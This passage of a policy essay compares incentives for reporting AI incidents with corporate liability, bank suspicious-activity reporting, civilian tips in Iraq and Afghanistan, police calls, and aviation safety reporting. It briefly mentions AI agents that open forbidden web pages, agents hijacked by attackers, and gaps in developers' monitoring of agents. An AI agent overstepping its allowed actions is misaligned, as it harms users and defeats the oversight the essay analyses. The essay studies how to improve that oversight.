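Suppose that the regulator would catch 15% of silent firms without any reports, and that reports add up to 40 percentage points. If s is the share of firms with something to report that do so, then p = 0.15 + 0.4s. Suppose also that firms' trust is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that a tenth of firms have trust above 0.9, a fifth above 0.8, and so on. The two conditions have to hold together: s must be the share of firms whose trust exceeds the threshold, and the threshold depends on s. With the same F, R and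 L as before, they give

s = (10p − 1) / 7 = (0.5 + 4s) / 7

so s = 1/6. About 16.7% of firms report, and the regulator catches 21.7% of the rest.

Suppose the loss from a broken promise rises from 8 to 12, perhaps because firms have seen a competitor's disclosures appear in a lawsuit. (L can exceed F because a firm that reports gives a full account in its own words.) If detection stayed at 21.7%, the share of firms that report would fall to 10.6%. But fewer reports also reduce detection, which makes silence safer, so some of the remaining firms stop reporting too. The share settles at 7.1%, with detection at 17.9%. About six percentage points of the drop come from the higher loss itself, and another three and a half come from the feedback.

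It works in the other direction too. If L falls from 8 to 6, the share that reports rises from 16.7% to 50%.

A fall in trust can do even more damage than a rise in L. Suppose L stays at 8, but firms' trust in the regulator is now spread evenly from 0 to 90%. Without any reports, p is 15% and a firm needs trust of 93% to report. No firm has that much, so nobody reports, although average trust has fallen only from 50% to 45%. A small fall in the average can hide the loss of the most trusting firms, which were the ones that reported before.

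These results depend heavily on the invented link between reports and detection. If a regulator learns nothing about one company's AI agents from a report about another's, the feedback disappears. Reporting also depends on what the regulator can find without help. With L at 8 and the original spread of trust, raising the detection rate in the absence of reports from 15% to 20% doubles the share that reports, to 33%, while cutting it to 10% leaves no reports. In models of civilians deciding whether to inform on insurgents, the civilians weigh similar risks, except that the people they fear most may be the ones they inform on.

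### Why a firm might prefer not to look

A firm that finds a failure must decide whether to report it. It can avoid that decision by not looking for failures, and penalties meant to make firms more careful can give them a reason not to look.

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, analysed this problem for companies that are liable for their employees' wrongdoing, however careful the companies were. Monitoring employees deters some wrongdoing, which lowers the company's expected fines. But it also creates records that help the government find and prove the remaining wrongdoing, which raises those fines. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give an example. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the government has a one-in-five chance of detecting each offence, so the company expects to pay one fine. With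 monitoring, only three break the law, but the chance of detecting each offence rises to one in two. The company now expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring.

Monitoring prevented two of the five offences but still left the company worse off. Raising the fine would not help, because the company would expect to pay one and a half of the larger fines with monitoring and only one without it. Hamdani and Klement make a related argument that penalties harsh enough to destroy a professional firm, such as an accounting firm, might discourage monitoring.

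Arlen and Kraakman would make the penalty depend on whether the company monitored itself. In the simplest version, a company that monitors properly pays no fine. If a company expects the fine for not monitoring to be twice the cost of monitoring, it will monitor. They prefer a version in which careful companies still pay a reduced penalty, because a company that pays nothing for the harm it causes will do too much of the harmful activity. In both versions, a court has to decide what proper monitoring is. That is hard for AI agents, since developers are still working out how to monitor them, but Arlen and Kraakman argue that even a badly specified duty produces some monitoring. The monitoring requirement that OpenAI proposed to California would create a duty of this kind.

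Pfaff and Sanchirico study firms that cannot tell whether they comply until they investigate. Environmental rules can be so complicated that this is common. The oil company Occidental Petroleum estimated that it had to check 140,000 points for leaks at just four sites in Texas. An AI developer with millions of agent transcripts is in a similar position.

They suggest that a regulator could infer whether a firm investigated from how the violation came to light. Suppose the regulator catches 30% of violations at firms that investigated and 15% at firms that didn't. Suppose also that, because investigations leave documents, 70% of the violations it catches at the first kind of firm come with an incriminating internal record, compared with 20% at the second. If the regulator fines a firm one and a third times the harm when it finds such a record and eight times the harm when it doesn't, both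 kinds of firm expect to pay the harm they caused, so investigating no longer raises the expected fine. (The article prints the first figure as one-third, but the expected fines match the harm only at one and a third.)

This means punishing a firm less when its own files prove that it knew about the problem. Most people would want the opposite, and a prosecutor would struggle to explain the lighter penalty to a jury. It makes sense only because the firm would otherwise keep no files. The rule would also have to work even if firms learned to plant harmless-looking audit records, and a regulator would need good estimates of how investigation affects detection.

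There is clear evidence that what AI companies find depends on how hard they look. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of the samples in the training or test runs behind two of its published cases, and that Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of four incidents. Neither fact shows that the companies wanted to miss anything, since monitoring costs money and first searches often miss things. But an outsider couldn't tell from low coverage alone whether a company was saving money or preferred not to know.

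*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports more direct evidence from cyberattack insurance, where companies trying to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers. Investigators' findings then stay secret so that they can't be used as evidence of negligence, and other companies never learn from them. The paper predicts the same for AI, which is reasonable because many of the same companies, insurers and law firms will be involved.

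### When a regulator gets too many reports

Severe penalties for failing to report can push firms to report too much. Banks, for example, must report transfers that look like money laundering, and American banks can face large fines if they don't. AmSouth Bank was fined $50 million. Since banks aren't fined for reporting innocent customers, they have a reason to file a report even when they have little suspicion.

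*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models a bank that can check whether a transfer looks suspicious and report it to the government, but can't convey how suspicious it is. With very low fines, the bank doesn't check. With moderate fines, it checks and reports the suspicious transfers. With very high fines, it reports every transfer to be safe.

An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose that 100 of a bank's 10,000 transfers are money laundering, and that its checks correctly classify 90% of the criminal transfers and 90% of the innocent ones. The bank flags 90 criminal transfers and 990 innocent ones, so one flagged transfer in 12 is criminal, compared with one in 100 overall. If the bank reports only these, investigators know where to start. But ten of the 8,920 transfers it didn't flag are also criminal. Suppose each report costs $50 to file and prosecutors would catch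 one in ten unreported launderers. The bank then saves money by reporting every transfer if the fine for each unreported case they catch exceeds about $446,000. Investigators would receive 10,000 reports, of which one in 100 is right, and the reports would no longer help them decide where to start.

In Takáts's model, having banks report everything is worse than having no fines, because the government prosecutes no more launderers than it would without any reports, while the banks still pay for all the checking and filing. The more harmful money laundering is, the smaller the fine needed to make a bank report everything, because the government investigates more serious crimes harder, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to be fined. Takáts therefore concludes that fines should go down as the harm goes up, which is the opposite of what most legislators would do.

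American figures fit the theory. The agency that collects the reports imposed $0.1 million in fines for failure to report in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed each year rose by about 20,000 annually in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 annually between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, and the agency complained that banks were filing reports regardless of suspicion. But these are national trends over only a few years, and investigators' priorities may have changed after the attacks of September 2001. Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections of Italian banks led to more reports, and not only low-quality ones.

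A bank reports on its customers, not on itself. An AI developer that reports its own failure risks more than $50 of paperwork, which should make it more selective about what it reports. The danger of over-reporting is greater for ambiguous events that a developer can admit with little harm to itself, such as an agent that opened a forbidden web page and did nothing there. A developer worried about the EU's large fines might send the regulator hundreds of reports like this, leaving the regulator unable to find the ones that needed action. Pfaff and Sanchirico raise the more cynical possibility that a firm might disclose its minor violations so that the regulator looks less closely for the serious ones.

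Takáts recommends lower fines, a period of safe harbour for banks that report well, and a fee for every report. A fee would work badly for AI incidents because it would also discourage developers from admitting serious failures. More informative reports seem a better remedy. In Takáts's model, banks flood the government with reports because a report can't show how worried they are, and California's "short and plain statement" of an incident has a similar weakness. A form with fields for how severe the incident was, how confident the developer is and whether the incident is still going on would at least help officials decide what to read first.

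### What the model leaves out

In all these models a firm reports only to reduce its own losses, but some people report because they think they should. An engineer, like a doctor, may regard disclosing a dangerous failure as part of the job, even if nobody would otherwise find out. If enough firms have such people in charge, a regulator will receive reports even when p is 5%. A promise of leniency may not affect these people much, but a regulator that treats them as suspects might.

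A firm may also gain from reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* distinguishes risks that reporters have a shared interest in exposing. If an attacker has found a way to hijack AI agents from several developers, each developer benefits when the others report what they have seen. R could be negative here, and the firm needs very little trust to report.

A company's concern for its reputation can encourage or discourage reporting, because customers may leave if it admits a failure or if they discover that it hid one. Arlen and Kraakman note that when the victims of wrongdoing are a firm's own customers, the market may punish the firm for detecting the wrongdoing and concealing it. A developer's hospital clients would probably forgive a prompt warning about wrong doses more easily than a late one, but they might never learn of an incident that harmed only strangers.

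The model also assumes that trust is fixed, but firms revise their trust in a regulator when they see how it treats others. A regulator that breaks one promise may collect a large fine but lose future reports from every firm that hears about it. An official who expects to leave office next year might still think the fine is worth it.

Most importantly, a manager's interests can differ from the company's. According to Arlen and Kraakman, managers of listed companies do much of the work of preventing and detecting wrongdoing but do not directly bear the company's liability. A manager who expects to leave before an incident comes to light has a personal reason to keep quiet, even when reporting it would cost the company less.

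Other employees may want to report when managers don't, and the managers can't be sure who will talk. Suppose everyone who knows about an incident has a 5% chance of telling the regulator, independently of the others. If five people know, the chance that at least one of them tells is 23%. If 20 know, it is 64%. With the earlier penalties, the trust the company needs before it reports then falls from 82% to 23%. A company can respond by telling fewer people about its failures, but that also leaves fewer people to fix them.

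## What civilians tell armies and police that have harmed them

AI regulators are too new to show how a regulator's conduct affects the tips it gets from employees and users, but armies have a longer record. An army fighting insurgents needs civilians to tell it where the insurgents are, and it sometimes kills civilians by accident. Researchers can therefore check whether civilians stop giving it information after such deaths.

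### Why armies need tips

Insurgents live among civilians and look like them. In Iraq after 2003, the American-led Coalition and its Iraqi allies had far more firepower than the insurgents and could reach almost any place, day or night, but they had to know where to go, which many civilians knew. *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) quotes a Shi'ite sheikh who told Sunni colleagues on a city council in 2006 that the fighters "don't pop up from the ground" and that some of those present knew who they were.

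Anbar, a province in western Iraq, illustrates what can happen when such people start talking. Residents had known for years who the insurgents were but lacked the will or the means to resist them. In late spring 2006, some local leaders decided to share information with the Coalition. Violence rose briefly in June and July, then fell steadily until the end of 2007 and stayed low. Other things were changing in Iraq at the time, so this example doesn't prove that sharing information reduced the violence.

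The Coalition also opened a national telephone hotline in January 2005, modelled on one the British Army had set up in Northern Ireland. One counterintelligence unit got 80% of its human intelligence, and the basis for all its operations, from tips, according to a military document cited in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016). Call centres received more than 5,000 calls a day, but three in four were harassment or death threats, apparently from insurgents trying to tie up the lines. In Afghanistan the Taliban ordered phone companies to switch off their towers at night so that villagers could not call.

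Some scholars of civil war argue that popular support hardly matters where the state is weak, because its army can't act on the tips civilians give it.

### The level of violence at which civilians inform

Berman and colleagues model the decision to inform as a contest between a government, a rebel group and a civilian community. The government chooses how much to spend on local services, such as clinics and rubbish collection, and how much military effort to make. At the same time, the rebels choose how much violence to use against the government. The community sees these choices and then decides how much to tell the government. The government can win control of the area only with both information and military effort.

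Under government control, the community enjoys services worth g but pays a cost n, which measures how much its norms favour the rebels. Under rebel control it gets no services and suffers v, the harm that rebel violence does to bystanders. It therefore prefers government control, and informs, if g − n is greater than −v. Rearranged, this is the model's main condition:

v > n − g

Suppose that n is 5 and the services are worth 2. The community stays silent as long as the harm from rebel violence is no more than 3, and tells the government everything once the harm is greater. Berman and colleagues call this threshold, where the community is indifferent, the "noncooperation" constraint. Better services lower it, so the rebels have to be more careful.

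The rebels don't know n, so they have to guess how much violence the community will put up with. In an example with invented numbers, suppose they know only that n is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. If the community informs, the government has an 80% chance of taking control. Each unit of violence does one unit of damage unless the government takes control, and attacks use none of the rebels' resources. With government services worth 2, the rebels do best by choosing violence of 5.25. The community then informs with a probability of 72.5%, and the expected damage is about 2.2. If the government doubles its services to 4, the rebels' best choice falls to 4.25, because more violence would make a tip too likely, and the expected damage falls to about 1.4.

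The government in this model does not care about the civilians' welfare. It provides services only to get information, and the services must depend on who controls the area, or they would give civilians no reason to inform. Berman and colleagues admit that assuming this dependence is extreme, because a road is hard to withdraw. But in a 2010 survey of 210 officers and officials who could run small aid projects in Afghanistan, 61% said they would halt a project if local people increased their support for anti-government groups.

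To test the model, the researchers compared violence in Iraqi districts with American spending there, which totaled $2.9 billion and went mostly to small local projects. Districts with more spending generally had more violence, as the model predicts, because a government that wants to reduce violence will often spend most where it is worst. Once the researchers accounted for such differences between districts, more spending was associated with less violence, especially for smaller projects and from 2007 onwards. They had no data on tips, so they could only infer that civilians were rewarding the government with information.

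The simple condition leaves out two things that matter for any authority that wants tips. One is harm by the government itself, which Berman and colleagues allow for in an appendix. The other is the danger of informing, since they assume that tips are anonymous. Both are easy to add in a rough form. Let w be the harm that government forces do to the community, r the expected punishment for informing, and h the chance that the government takes control if it has the information. If the community simply adds up its gains and losses, it informs when

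v > n + w − g + r/h

With n at 5, g at 2 and the other terms at zero, the threshold was 3. If government forces do harm of 2, it rises to 5. A force can also lose tips by being ineffective, because the risk of punishment raises the threshold more when the government is less likely to succeed. If the expected punishment is 1 and the government succeeds four times in five, that risk adds 1.25 to the threshold. If the government succeeds only once in five, the same risk adds 5, since civilians would be risking punishment for a tip that will probably achieve nothing.

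### Tips after civilian deaths in Iraq

For years researchers had data on violence but not on tips, because armies keep tips secret. Shaver and Shapiro obtained declassified American briefings that charted the number of useful tips each week in 13 of Iraq's 18 provinces, which together accounted for 99% of recorded combat incidents. The charts covered 60 weeks from June 2007. They came without the underlying numbers, so the researchers used software to read the numbers off them.

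The charts counted only the calls that operators had classified as useful. A count of all calls would have measured mostly the insurgents' efforts to jam the line. In Basra, where staff kept daily records of fake and nuisance calls, these outnumbered legitimate ones by 10 to 1 on some days and 240 to 1 on others.

Shaver and Shapiro took their data on civilian deaths from Iraq Body Count, an organisation that collects press reports. They counted civilians killed accidentally by either side during fighting, and separated these deaths from deliberate killings, which insurgents might have used to frighten informers. They then compared the weekly change in each province's tips with the change in accidental deaths a week earlier.

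The comparison relies on chance, because whether a roadside bomb kills nobody or five bystanders depends partly on who happens to be passing. Slower changes, such as the arrival of more troops or a shift in local politics, could affect both deaths and tips, but they would rarely cause a sudden jump from one week to the next.

For each civilian whom the Coalition killed, the province produced about 0.8 fewer useful tips in the following week (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.1 fewer), and for each civilian whom insurgents killed, about 0.5 more (0.1 to 0.9 more). These changes are small. In the median week in which insurgents killed any civilians by accident, they killed four, which would bring in about two extra tips. The median province received 24 useful tips a week, and a few very busy provinces raised the average to 212. Still, one good tip could matter a lot. A tip in 2007 led Coalition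 forces to a bomb factory in western Iraq that held canisters of chlorine and several barrels of nitric acid.

The results held up well when the researchers changed the method, and most other reasonable versions of the calculation gave larger effects. Deaths in the following week had almost no relation to tips in the current one, as one would expect if deaths influence tips and no common trend drives both. The finding about insurgent killings is the weaker of the two. Without Baghdad, its confidence interval just includes zero, while the interval for Coalition killings does not. Tips rose after insurgent killings, but they would have fallen if people simply stayed indoors after any killing and saw less to report.

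The figures above come from Shaver and Shapiro's 2016 working paper. The journal version, *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (2021), reports effects in the same directions, but its estimates may differ.

### Why silence is the easier response

The drop in tips after the Coalition killed civilians was about 60% larger than the rise after insurgents did. Shaver and Shapiro had predicted a gap like this, because people angry with the insurgents had to risk their lives to inform on them. Insurgents checked the call records on people's phones at improvised checkpoints, and would almost certainly torture and kill an informer they caught. People angry with the Coalition could withhold information, as most Iraqis already did without being punished.

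The reasoning is convincing, but the data support it only weakly. In the baseline calculation, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 16% of the time if the two effects were equally strong (p = 0.16). The difference was statistically significant in some other versions of the calculation.

The study also cannot show people's motives. A civilian might stop calling because they are angry, or because they no longer think the Coalition would govern better. Neither motive is quite a loss of trust in the Coalition's promises. A family whose son died in crossfire may still believe that the hotline is anonymous but see no reason to help the people who run it.

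### From tips to cleared bombs in Afghanistan

The Iraqi data don't show what soldiers did with the tips. Wright, Condra and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations*. They used declassified military records from Afghanistan between 2006 and 2014, including 97,006 records of intelligence from civilians. Some of this intelligence came through hotlines, but much came from conversations with soldiers and from regular sources.

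Tips increased in the week after insurgent attacks that injured or killed civilians. The estimate implies about one extra tip for every five or six such attacks. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies) in the number of these attacks went with a rise of 0.03 standard deviations in tips. Because tips were rare, with roughly one every two weeks in an average district of about 64,000 people, that small rise amounts to 12% more tips than usual.

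Civilians responded to some weapons and not to others, apparently because they punish whoever hurt them only if they can tell who it was. Wright and colleagues found no discernible increase in tips after mortar and rocket attacks that harmed civilians. A mortar shell can come from far away, and the people it hits often can't see who fired it, whereas a roadside bomb almost certainly belongs to the insurgents.

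When civilians gave more tips, soldiers also cleared more roadside bombs, found more weapons caches, raided more safe houses and captured more insurgents a week later. Wright and colleagues estimate that soldiers cleared one additional bomb for every 12 tips about bombs, but their main results seem to imply one for every 24 (0.041 bombs per tip). Either way, most tips did not lead to a cleared bomb within a week. Some probably arrived too late or were wrong, and others may have helped later.

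The researchers could measure how civilians reacted to harm by insurgents, but not how they reacted to harm by the forces that received the tips, which is the half of the theory that matters most for an authority's own conduct. International forces had collected data on the civilians whom they and the Afghan government harmed, but the researchers tried for several years to get detailed records and failed.

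Interviewers asked 86,524 Afghans in 2013 and 2014 whether they would report a roadside bomb if they knew of one, and 45% said they were very likely to. Among otherwise similar people, those who thought the government did too little to avoid harming civilians were about nine percentage points less likely to say this, while those who thought the same of the insurgents were about 11 points more likely. Unlike in Iraq, the reaction against the government was no larger than the reaction against the insurgents. But answering a survey carries none of the danger of giving a real tip, and people who already dislike the government may both judge it more harshly and be less willing to help it.

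### Fewer attacks after shelling in Chechnya

If civilians give an army less information after it harms them, insurgents should find it easier to attack. Condra and Shapiro (2010), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, found this pattern in Iraq, where insurgent attacks rose after the Coalition killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians. Both changes lasted less than four weeks.

*Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall, 2009) found the opposite in Chechnya, a republic in southern Russia where the Russian army fought separatist and Islamist rebels. Lyall studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on populated places between 2000 and 2005, which together killed at least 265 people.

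Lyall paired each shelled village with a similar one that the artillery had not hit, and counted insurgent attacks in both for 90 days before and after the strike. The comparison is unusually good because the shelling was close to random. Most of it came from a base whose gunners followed a Russian doctrine of firing at unpredictable times to make movement dangerous. The rest came mainly from a base where soldiers fired by accident or while drunk.

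The average number of attacks fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the comparison villages. The drop in the shelled villages was larger by about half an attack per village, or 24% of their earlier average. Attacks in neighbouring villages did not rise, so the insurgents did not seem to have moved there.

Lyall suggests that villagers may have blamed the insurgents for drawing fire and pressed them to stop, or that the shelling showed that the insurgents could not protect anyone. The study has no data on what villagers told the Russians. Attacks could have fallen whether villagers informed more, out of fear or exhaustion, or told the Russians nothing while the insurgents lay low. An authority that frightens people may reduce the conduct it wants to stop and still know less about what remains, so a fall in attacks in Chechnya does not contradict a fall in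 tips in Iraq.

The 90-day limit has also drawn criticism. *Random or Retributive?* (2016) used ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages and found that revenge came too late for Lyall's method to detect. Where the Russians had struck at random, insurgent activity increased in the same area after at least six months. Where they had struck to punish a village, avengers waited at least nine months and acted somewhere else to avoid bringing another punishment on their own people.

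Lyall had considered whether the reaction might be slow, and found that the first attack after a strike was most likely to come within two weeks. That finding may apply more to insurgents who were already fighting than to relatives who took up arms later. Lyall also warned against drawing long-run conclusions, and stressed that the study did not endorse shelling civilians, which is a war crime. The disagreement is mostly about timing, and a regulator that judged a crackdown by its first three months could also miss a slower reaction.

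### Calls to the police after a beating

Peacetime police are a closer comparison for a regulator than soldiers are. Police too learn of most crimes because somebody tells them, and people seldom risk their lives by calling.

In October 2004, off-duty police officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man. The public learned of the beating from a newspaper report the following February. Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016), in *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, compared emergency calls before and after the report, controlling for crime and earlier calling patterns. They estimated that the city's residents made about 22,200 fewer calls than they otherwise would have, with the largest drops in Black neighbourhoods.

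Zoorob (2020), in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, reanalysed the data and found that the result depended on the last week, 47 weeks after the story, which had an abnormal number of calls. An extreme value at the end of a series can bend the line a model fits to it and so change the estimate of a drop many months earlier. Without that week, the same analysis showed no statistically significant effect. A plot of the raw numbers also showed that calls stayed stable in the weeks around the story, when one would expect the strongest reaction.

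Desmond and colleagues defended their conclusion in a published reply, but a finding that depends so heavily on how one treats the last week of data is weak evidence on its own. Zoorob's result does not prove that police violence has no effect on reporting. Milwaukee is one city, and many of its residents may have thought badly of the police long before they read about Jude, and so learned little from his case.

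Counts of calls to the police have the same weakness as raw counts of AI incidents. If crime rises after a scandal, calls can stay level while a growing share of crimes goes unreported.

*Police Violence Reduces Civilian Cooperation and Engagement with Law Enforcement* (Ang, Bencsik and colleagues, 2021) partly avoids this problem by comparing calls to the police with gunshots in eight American cities, where microphones detect gunfire whether or not anyone calls. Calls per gunshot fell sharply after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020. The fall occurred in both white and non-white neighbourhoods and lasted for months.

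This is better evidence than the Milwaukee study because it covers more places and has an independent measure of at least one kind of crime. But the ratio can also fall because gunfire rises while other reasons for calling the police do not, and the pandemic and mass protests in the summer of 2020 may also have affected it. Floyd's death was also unusual in that almost every American heard about it. Most misconduct by officials gets far less attention, so fewer people can react to it.

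### Trying to build trust in six countries

If misconduct can reduce cooperation, better relations might increase it. Many police forces have tried community policing, in which officers patrol on foot, hold meetings with residents and ask them about local problems. *Community policing does not build citizen trust in police or reduce crime in the Global South* (Blair et al., 2021) tested this approach through coordinated field experiments in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda. Each police force used a locally adapted version, and the researchers compared areas that received it with areas that did not.

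The programme did not increase residents' trust in the police or their cooperation with them, and crime did not fall. The researchers pointed to practical failures: police leaders did not prioritise the programme for long, officers moved to other posts, and the police lacked the resources to follow up on problems residents raised.

The programme failed to raise trust, so the trial could not test whether people would share more information if they trusted the police more. It does show that asking people to talk is not enough to earn their trust. Someone who goes to a meeting, reports a problem and sees nothing happen may well decide the next meeting isn't worth attending. The rough extension of the civilian model also suggests this, because people gain little from giving a tip if the authority probably won't act on it.

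### What carries over to AI

In AI oversight, the people most like these civilians are users, employees and victims who might tip off a regulator about a developer or deployer. None of the studies covered insurgents who turned themselves in, so they offer little guidance on self-reports.

Even for tips, the stakes are so different that nobody can convert 0.8 tips per civilian death into an estimate of what a regulator loses by mishandling a complaint. Exposing a nurse's name to her employer or ignoring an engineer's warning would be a serious failure, but it is not like killing someone's child and might affect future tips much less. It might also affect them more, because it directly concerns how the regulator handles information, while a stray shell is unrelated to how an army handles tips.

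Staying silent is probably easy in AI oversight too. A clinician who notices that a dosing tool makes mistakes can fill in a form, spend an hour answering questions and perhaps annoy the hospital's management, or can override the dose and go home. If the regulator has given clinicians any reason to dislike it, they can punish it just by not reporting. A legal duty to report would change this by making silence risky too. Shaver and Shapiro mention former East Germany as an extreme case, where informing was so common that people who refused came under suspicion.

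Retaliation works similarly in both settings, though the danger is far smaller in AI. Insurgents might torture and kill an informer, while an AI company might fire one or damage their career. Ordinary chatbot users risk almost nothing by complaining, so they should need less encouragement than employees, but they also know less about what went wrong. For employees, the model suggests that protection from dismissal and a regulator that acts on tips can partly substitute for each other, because people will accept more risk when a tip is likely to achieve something. California doesn't require officials to review the public's reports of AI incidents, which makes it harder to believe that a report will matter.

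The most awkward difference between AI and war is that blame is harder to assign for the harm AI does. Afghans gave more tips after insurgents hurt them, but apparently not when the harm came from a mortar and they could not tell who had fired it. Harm from AI is often similarly hard to trace, because a patient or a rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved. People who do not know that a developer harmed them will not report that developer, however much they trust the regulator. This weakens the hope that careless companies will prompt many tips in the way that careless insurgents prompted a few.

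The effect of lost trust on a regulator also depends on how many people know about an incident. In the model by Berman and colleagues, the regulator needs only one willing informer to learn of it. In the earlier example, each person who knew about an incident had a 5% chance of reporting it. Suppose a scandal at the regulator halves that chance. If 20 people know, the chance that the regulator hears about the incident falls from 64% to 40%. If 200 people know, it falls only from almost 100% to about 99%. Losing trust would therefore make a regulator much less likely to hear about incidents that a small team has kept to itself, but hardly less likely to hear about failures that a whole company or thousands of users have seen.

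Any regulator that opens a hotline should also expect to spend much of its effort sorting tips. The Iraqi hotline was useful because operators separated real information from abuse and recorded which tips had led to something. An AI regulator is unlikely to get as many death threats, but it will get mistaken complaints, complaints made out of grudges, and perhaps reports arranged by a competitor, all of which are easy to write with a chatbot.

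## Safety reports in aviation and medicine

Aviation authorities and hospitals ask people to report their own mistakes as well as other people's, whereas armies and police mostly ask civilians to inform on others. Many of these authorities and hospitals promise not to punish people who report their own mistakes. A few countries have strengthened or weakened that promise, so researchers can compare the number of reports before and after the change.

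### How American pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

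The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its role in punishing pilots would discourage them from trusting the programme. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over anyone's licence, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the FAA still helps to fund it.

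Anyone can file a report with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. The form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and one of them may use the contact details to phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip with a date stamp, removes anything else that could identify the people involved, and destroys the original. The analysts are not allowed to work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

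The strip proves that the reporter filed a report. The FAA never sees the report with a name on it and may not use it to punish anyone, but it may learn of the same violation another way, such as from a controller. It can then record a violation, but the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) waives the fine or licence suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years, and the pilot can prove that they reported to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or events showing that the pilot is unfit to fly. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the name attached.

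A pilot who has made an honest mistake therefore has little to lose by reporting it. In one report in NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), a private pilot describes flying half a mile into controlled airspace at Monterey, California, and turning back after about a minute. The pilot had called air traffic control at least four times without an answer. The pilot explains that radio reception south of Carmel has been poor for years and that a transceiver on a nearby ridge would fix it. An investigator who knew only about the violation might never have learned of the reception problem.

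NASA's aviation safety reporting programme received 11,992 reports in June 2026, up from about 400 a month in its first years. Almost half of the June reports came from airline and air taxi pilots. NASA also sent 35 safety alerts that month to organisations that could fix a problem, though it cannot order them to fix it.

Most people who report to ASRS now tell their employer first, so the growth in reports does not simply mean that more people have decided to write to NASA. NASA's *Supporting Statement* for the renewal of the programme estimates that ASRS receives 126,000 reports a year, and that airlines forward 107,100 of them (85%) from their own reporting programmes.

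### When employers can punish too

Many of those airline programmes rest on an agreement, known as an Aviation Safety Action Program, between the airline, the employees' union and the FAA. Representatives of all three review each report. If they accept it, the FAA doesn't penalise the employee, and the agreement limits what the airline may do to them.

Between 2006 and 2008, pilots' reporting programmes lapsed at Delta, Comair and American Airlines after the airlines and unions disagreed about whether the company could discipline pilots for what they had reported. Even a pilot who trusted the FAA completely could fear the airline. It is impossible to tell from these lapses how many reports were lost, because pilots could still write to NASA directly.

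Even a complete count would depend on the amount of activity, as raw counts of AI incidents do. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%, although pilots had the same protection in both years. The pandemic probably caused the fall by grounding much of the world's air traffic.

### Denmark strengthens its promise

In 1997, Denmark's aviation regulator had to reveal the contents of pilots' reports under the freedom of information law. Airlines complained, and the regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors. The pilots had lost only confidentiality, since the old system had never protected them from prosecution.

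In 2001 the Danish parliament unanimously passed a law offering both immunity and confidentiality to people who report aviation incidents. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) sets out the terms. Anyone who reports an incident within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline for it, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence. An employer may still retrain a controller or take one off duty if safety requires it. Officials who reveal a reporter's identity commit an offence.

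The law also made it risky not to report incidents. Pilots and controllers can be fined for failing to report one, and they often witness each other's mistakes. If a pilot reports a controller's error, the controller keeps the immunity only by reporting it too. Each therefore has a reason to report before finding out whether the other has.

Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for the United Nations' aviation agency, states that pilots' reports rose by more than 75%. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About 24% concerned air traffic control events of a kind that, according to the paper, had previously gone unreported. The increase lasted, with the regulator still averaging about 3,700 reports a year up to early 2007.

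This is good evidence that the whole package worked, but not of how much of the increase came from immunity, because the same law made reporting compulsory and the regulator also introduced new forms and told each profession what to report. The paper also does not give the years it compared. If the 75% rise began from the depressed level of 1998, it would have brought reports to only about 88% of their 1996 level.

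Dekker and Laursen, who study safety in organisations, claim more broadly that systems that switched to confidentiality all saw a huge increase in reports. One of the two works they cite as examples is by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Denmark's air traffic control company, so their claim rests at least partly on the Danish case.

### The Netherlands prosecutes three controllers

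On a foggy day in December 1998, a Delta Air Lines jet was accelerating for take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. They stopped in time. Investigators found several faults in the control tower, including badly labelled buttons on a new panel for the runway stop lights.

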